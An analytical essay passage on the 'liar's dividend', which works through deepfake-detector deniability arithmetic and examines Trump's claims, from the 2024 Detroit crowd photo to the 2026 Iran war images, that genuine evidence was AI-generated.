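Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 80 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. A viewer who thinks 90 percent of recordings are genuine would expect 855 of every 900 genuine recordings and 20 of every 100 fakes to pass. Deniability, the chance that a recording that passes is fake, is then 20 in 875, or about 2 percent. If the viewer thinks only half are genuine, the expected passes are 475 of every 500 genuine recordings and 100 of every 500 fakes, and deniability rises to about 17 percent.

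The detector and the recording are the same in both cases. Only the viewer's belief about how common fakes are has changed. Informational uncertainty can therefore work even on someone who reasons perfectly well, because a politician who persuades people that fakes are everywhere lowers g. Oppositional rallying can also lower g for one recording if it persuades people that these particular opponents are likely to fake things.

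The hit rate also changes. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested twenty detectors on ten generators from the previous four years and found that accuracy fell over time from 99.5 to 76 percent. These figures cannot be used directly in the formula, because accuracy is not the same as the hit rate, but they show why nobody should treat s as fixed. If the hypothetical detector caught only half of all fakes, deniability at even odds would double to about 34 percent.

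As more genuine recordings carry digital signatures, an unsigned one looks more suspicious. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, 30 percent of recordings are fake and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes. An unsigned recording that passes the detector has a 96 percent chance of being genuine if nobody uses signatures, but only a 69 percent chance if 90 percent of genuine recordings are signed. Signing would therefore protect people with suitable equipment but make it easier to deny what a bystander filmed on an old phone.

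The formula describes how much doubt is reasonable, and real voters may feel more or less. Darapaneni and colleagues say that most voters probably do not revise their beliefs this way. The formula also leaves out support that a politician gains without changing anyone's mind about the evidence, and such support may be a large part of what the experiments measured.

Several recordings of the same event can make it much harder to deny. Each recording that passes the original hypothetical detector multiplies the odds that it is genuine by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. Suppose an event is either real or wholly faked, and a viewer starts at even odds. After three recordings pass, the odds are about 107 to 1 that the event was real, and the chance that it was faked is about 1 percent.

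That calculation assumes the detector's errors are independent. If one person made all three clips with the same generator, a detector that missed the first would probably miss the others, and the chance of a fake could stay close to 17 percent. Errors on recordings by unconnected people are closer to independent.

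## How well the Detroit claim fits the idea, and the claims that followed

The Detroit claim soon became a common illustration of the liar's dividend. The ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, used it to explain the idea in an article about false stories in the 2024 election. Farid made the fullest case for it, telling Joffe-Block that "the mere existence of deepfakes and generative AI allows people to deny reality", because anyone who disliked the size of Harris's crowd could say that the photos and videos were fake. He called this "a pretty good strategy" for someone who wanted voters to doubt what they saw. It troubled him that the question was so easy, and he asked what hope people had with complex problems if they could not agree about a photo of one event in one city on one day.

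The Detroit claim has the basic elements of the idea, because the photo was genuine and Trump called it an AI fake. The accusation also drew on real developments. By August 2024 anyone could generate a picture of a cheering crowd, and people were sharing several fake images of Harris crowds that same weekend. In other respects, though, the claim is an awkward example.

### Whose evidence, and how much of it

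Chesney and Citron were thinking of someone who is caught on an incriminating recording and escapes blame by calling it fake. The Detroit photo showed that many people had turned out for Harris, which was unwelcome to Trump but was not evidence that he had done anything wrong. He used the accusation to attack, not to escape blame. The episode therefore fits a broad definition of the liar's dividend, which covers any benefit from falsely calling real evidence fake, better than it fits the original one. The experiments measured how far a false denial protects a politician from a scandal of his own, not what he gains by attacking evidence of a rival's popularity.

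Farid's description matches informational uncertainty, but Trump's 11 August post was oppositional rallying, because he was certain that the crowd did not exist and that Harris had cheated. He claimed to be uncertain only on 14 August, when a reporter challenged him.

Another difficulty is that casting doubt on a recording should work best when nobody can check it, but many independent cameras had recorded this crowd. People who believed Trump had probably not seen the other recordings, did not trust them, or did not want to trust them.

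It is also unclear whether Trump was lying, as the name of the idea implies. He copied a rumour that many people were already sharing, and he may have believed it. Novak (2026) recalls in *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI* that Trump has also made the opposite mistake, insisting that a doctored photo of gang lettering on a man's hand was authentic. But he did not withdraw the Detroit claim even after the reporter told him that video disproved it.

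### What the AI accusation added

Trump was disputing crowd sizes long before generative AI. He began his first term by overstating the attendance at his inauguration in January 2017, as FactCheck.org's *Harris Drew a Crowd in Detroit, But Detractors Spread Bogus Claim* points out. GZERO Media called the Detroit claim an AI "upgrade" of his older crowd-size lies. Farid's word "allows" is therefore too strong if it means people could not deny such things before. At most, AI made this denial easier or more convincing.

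Calling the photo an AI fake probably did help Trump in some ways. If he had written only that few people came, anyone could have answered him with the photo. The accusation gave his supporters a reason to ignore that answer. It also turned an argument about numbers into a charge of cheating, which he used to call for Harris's disqualification. And it gave people something to do, since they could enlarge the plane's engine in the photo and look for the supposedly missing crowd themselves.

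Trump and others could have called the crowd fake without generative AI. According to the ADL, some influencers who doubted the pictures suggested they were CGI, an older kind of computer graphics, and Trump could have accused Harris of ordinary photo editing. Perhaps AI mainly made it believable that a campaign had invented thousands of people within hours. It is hard to say how much that mattered, because in the one experiment that compared a plain denial with a claim that exploited uncertainty about fakes, the two worked about equally well.

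### Keeping a belief

Mike Caulfield, who has studied how rumours spread, gives the technology little role in his explanation of the episode. In his newsletter, *The End(s) of Argument*, he argued that week that researchers have put too much effort into studying misinformation as a means of persuasion. He thinks most of it is "offered as a service for people to maintain their beliefs" when the evidence has turned against them. A thread on the discussion site Tildes, *What "misinformation" is actually usually about*, reproduces long passages from the newsletter.

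In August 2024 the presidential race had suddenly changed, and Harris's crowds threatened what many Trump supporters believed about it. People expect one another to give reasons for what they say in public, so these supporters were under pressure to justify rejecting the photo rather than admit that no photo would change their minds. Finding reasons takes more work as contrary evidence piles up, and the close-up of the engine gave them one that somebody else had already found.

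People on the left wanted reassurance too. While Trump's supporters were studying Harris's photos, many of his opponents shared images of a mostly empty Trump rally in Bozeman, Montana, as a sign that his campaign was falling apart. Much of that footage came from before the venue had filled. The Harris campaign similarly compared pictures of Trump's Atlanta rally with a larger crowd that Harris had drawn at the same venue days earlier. Both sets of images were real, and the people who posted them misled others only about what the images showed. This supports Caulfield's point, since people who wanted evidence of a rival's weakness found it without mentioning AI.

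Mert Bayar, a researcher at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, thought the claim probably resonated with Trump supporters who also believed that Democrats had stolen the 2020 election, as part of "a belief system of not trusting the other party". Caulfield observes that many people who deny the 2020 result treat crowd size as evidence. If they think Trump must have won because his crowds were bigger, a huge crowd for Harris challenges their reasoning, but they can take a fake one as further proof that Democrats cheat. Sanders had warned of the reverse effect, that people who believed the crowd was fake would more readily believe a story about fake votes. The two beliefs could therefore reinforce each other.

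Research on other cases gives Caulfield some support. The Reuters Institute's *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?* (2024) describes a study of Twitter in 2016 in which 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of all exposures to "fake news" sites. It reports that people who see the most misinformation tend to be those who go looking for it. This pattern fits Detroit only partly, because a presidential candidate made the claim and news organisations repeated it while correcting it, so many people must have seen it without looking for it. Sacha Altay, a misinformation researcher at the University of Zurich, argues in the same article that falsehoods from politicians are more consequential than those from ordinary users.

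In a case from Sudan, Mohamed found that politics also shaped how people judged a recording that really was fake. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted audio that he said was the Sudanese general Abdel Fattah al-Burhan discussing an attack on civilians. Investigators found that it was AI-generated. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned AI. People mostly rejected the recording because the story clashed with their political views, and some accepted it but explained it in a way that suited their views. The figure is a rough guide, because commenters may notice signs of AI without mentioning them, but it suggests that many people decide whether a recording is real without examining it closely.

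Caulfield's explanation is compatible with the liar's dividend, because it covers why people accept such claims, while the liar's dividend concerns what the speaker gains. If the Detroit claim kept discouraged supporters from losing faith in him, Trump benefited even if he persuaded nobody new.

### An effect that nobody measured

No poll or study appears to have measured how many people believed the Detroit claim or whether it changed their view of either candidate, so the dividend in this case is unknown.

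The nearest poll came from YouGov on 14 August 2024, three days after Trump's post. The Miami Herald's *Do Americans think Trump or Harris rallies draw bigger crowds?* reports that YouGov asked 5,850 American adults whose rallies typically drew more people. Trump led Harris by 38 percent to 32, while 11 percent thought their crowds were equal and 18 percent didn't know. Among Republicans, 79 percent chose Trump, and among Democrats, 65 percent chose Harris. The answers followed party lines, but a person could think Trump's crowds were usually bigger without believing his claim about the airport photo. YouGov had no matching figure from before the post, so the poll cannot show whether opinions changed.

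A larger survey of campaign falsehoods did not include the Detroit claim. Bright Line Watch's *America confronts the state of its politics in 2024* (2024), by a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, asked 2,750 people that autumn about nine statements, five of them false. Eighty percent of Republicans endorsed the claim that Democrats were trying to win by letting unauthorized immigrants vote, but only 25 percent endorsed the claim that Harris was not a citizen. That range is too wide to estimate belief in the Detroit claim from belief in other false claims about Democrats.

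The survey shows that people can doubt a heavily documented event without any mention of AI. Among Democrats, 38 percent endorsed the idea that the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump was staged. Some of these answers may not reflect firm beliefs, since 15 percent of all respondents said both that one person had acted alone and that the event was staged.

These numbers make Bayar's explanation plausible, but it is untested. Only 38 percent of Republicans, and 23 percent of those who felt more loyal to Trump than to the party, said that Biden was the rightful winner in 2020. Trump therefore had a large audience that held the belief Bayar describes. A survey at the time could have tested whether those people were more likely than other Republicans to believe the Detroit claim.

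### "Just blame AI"

Trump kept making such accusations after he returned to the White House. On 2 September 2025 he told reporters that a video of objects falling from an upstairs window of the White House had "got to be fake". According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025), he said the windows were sealed, bulletproof and about 600 pounds each. Hours earlier, his press office had told news outlets the video showed "a contractor who was doing regular maintenance while the President was gone". TIME describes a person in white trousers putting a foot out on the sill and dropping what looks like a black plastic bag.

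In the same exchange he said, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." The remark was an aside, possibly a joke, in a complaint about fake videos, which he called a drawback of AI. People often quote it as a confession. It does describe the liar's dividend, and he said it twice, the first time as something he might have to do himself.

Little was at stake in a bag falling from a window. The video attracted attention partly because, as Smith (2025) reports in Fortune, Trump was making his first public appearance in nearly a week amid rumours about his health. There was strong evidence that the video was real, mainly the White House's explanation of it. Farid also found that the shadows were physically consistent and that the flags moved naturally. Because the explanation was harmless, Trump had little to gain by contradicting his own staff, and he may simply have made a mistake because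 he was sure the windows didn't open.

### The BBC's edited speech

Trump's complaint about the BBC had more substance. Days before the 2024 election, the BBC's *Panorama* showed a documentary that included parts of his speech of 6 January 2021, given shortly before his supporters attacked the Capitol. According to Fortune (2025), the programme joined three quotations from two parts of the speech, almost an hour apart, so that he seemed to urge the crowd in a single statement to march with him and "fight like hell". It left out a passage asking supporters to demonstrate peacefully. The BBC's chairman apologised for an "error of judgment", and its director-general resigned.

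In December 2025, just before suing the BBC, Trump said that it had him saying things he never said. "I guess they used AI or something," he added, according to Press Gazette, a British publication about journalism. On 17 March 2026 he stated this as fact, telling reporters in the Oval Office, "I didn't say them, it was AI generated," as quoted in The Anglo-Celt's *Donald Trump criticises BBC as ‘corrupt, fraudulent news’*.

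The evidence against the claim that the BBC used AI is about as strong as it could be. The words are Trump's own, and anyone can compare the clip with the full speech. Payne (2026), in *BBC Did NOT Use AI To Fabricate Trump's Jan. 6, 2021, Remarks*, also points out that Trump's lawsuit does not allege AI and objects only to how the BBC joined the passages. The stakes were high, including a multibillion-dollar lawsuit and Trump's responsibility for the events of 6 January.

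This case is closer to the original idea than Detroit, because the recording concerned Trump's own conduct. But the clip was not entirely genuine evidence, because it had been edited, and Trump had a fair grievance about that. Instead, he falsely blamed AI. That claim may have been more useful to him in public, since complaining only about the editing would have left intact the fact that he said "fight like hell".

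### The crowd in Iran

The closest parallel to the Detroit claim came on 15 March 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran. Trump told reporters on Air Force One that images of about 250,000 Iranians expressing love for Khamenei were "totally AI generated" and that the rally "never took place". The full exchange appears in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One, 3.15.26* (2026).

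As in 2024, an opponent had drawn a crowd and Trump said it did not exist. His reasoning is clearer here than it was then. He said the pictures had surprised him because he knew how much Iranians hated their leaders, and he insisted that nobody familiar with Iran could believe so many people would turn out to praise Khamenei. He offered no evidence from the images. He started from a belief about the leader's popularity and concluded that the crowd must be fake, which is the process Caulfield describes.

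According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, several pro-government demonstrations had taken place since the war began, and Reuters and many other organisations had published photos of crowds in Tehran after Mojtaba Khamenei became supreme leader. That makes it very unlikely that the support Trump denied was all invented. But Reuters searched briefly and found no Western report that gave a figure of 250,000, and Trump did not say which reports he meant. Without a particular picture, nobody could examine the evidence the way journalists examined the Detroit photo.

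The stakes were also higher than in Detroit. Trump was now a wartime president, and the images bore on whether Iranians supported the government he was trying to defeat. He accused reporters of knowing that the rally was fake, and when one said he hadn't known, Trump replied, "You know it." He said news organisations "shouldn't be allowed to do it". The day before, the head of the federal broadcasting regulator had threatened to take licences from broadcasters that did not "correct course" in their coverage. Trump's government in 2026 therefore had some power over the people who showed the crowd, whereas in 2024 he could only demand that Harris leave the race.

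Trump made two other accusations about AI that day, and one was largely right. He said that Iran had shown fake pictures of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire. PolitiFact (2026) examined posts claiming that Iran had sunk the ship and found no credible reports that it had. He also said that Iran's explosive "kamikaze boats" did not exist, but Reuters had verified footage from the Iraqi port of Basra in which such boats appeared to attack two fuel tankers, killing at least one crew member. Because fakes really were circulating, listeners had some reason to take all three accusations seriously, a difficulty that Chesney and Citron had predicted.

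### The bombed school

On the first day of the war a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Iran. The UN said around 150 people died, while Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. When a reporter asked on 15 March whether the United States was looking more likely to be at fault, Trump said, "We don't know. That's under investigation."

In a Fox News interview on 14 July, a reporter told Trump that images from the site showed what appeared to be fragments of American Tomahawk missiles, and asked whether old intelligence or a mistake could have led to the strike. He agreed that this was possible, then said it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated".

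Novak found no evidence that AI had produced images of the aftermath, and reported that independent researchers had concluded that the weapon was a Tomahawk, which the United States uses and Iran does not. The evidence for the strike, the deaths and American responsibility is strong, though the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility and its inquiries were reportedly still going on.

Of all these claims, this one comes closest to what Chesney and Citron described. The images pointed to a grave wrong by forces under Trump's command, and he only had to raise the possibility that they were false, without proving or even asserting it. This is informational uncertainty in its simplest form. The images were also harder for the public to check than the Detroit photo, because no crowd of American journalists had been beside the school. As with Detroit, no study has measured whether the remark changed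 anyone's mind.

Some of the images that Trump's White House calls fake are fake. In September 2026, pictures that seemed to show Trump kissing an aide, Natalie Harp, on a golf course drew millions of views. The White House called them "clearly" fake, and Nover and Waldvogel (2026) confirmed this using detection tools from OpenAI and Google in their Washington Post article, *Images of Trump kissing Natalie Harp went viral. They're AI-generated fakes*. One of the hands had six fingers. The White House also blamed Democrats for the pictures, although the reporters had found no clear origin for them.
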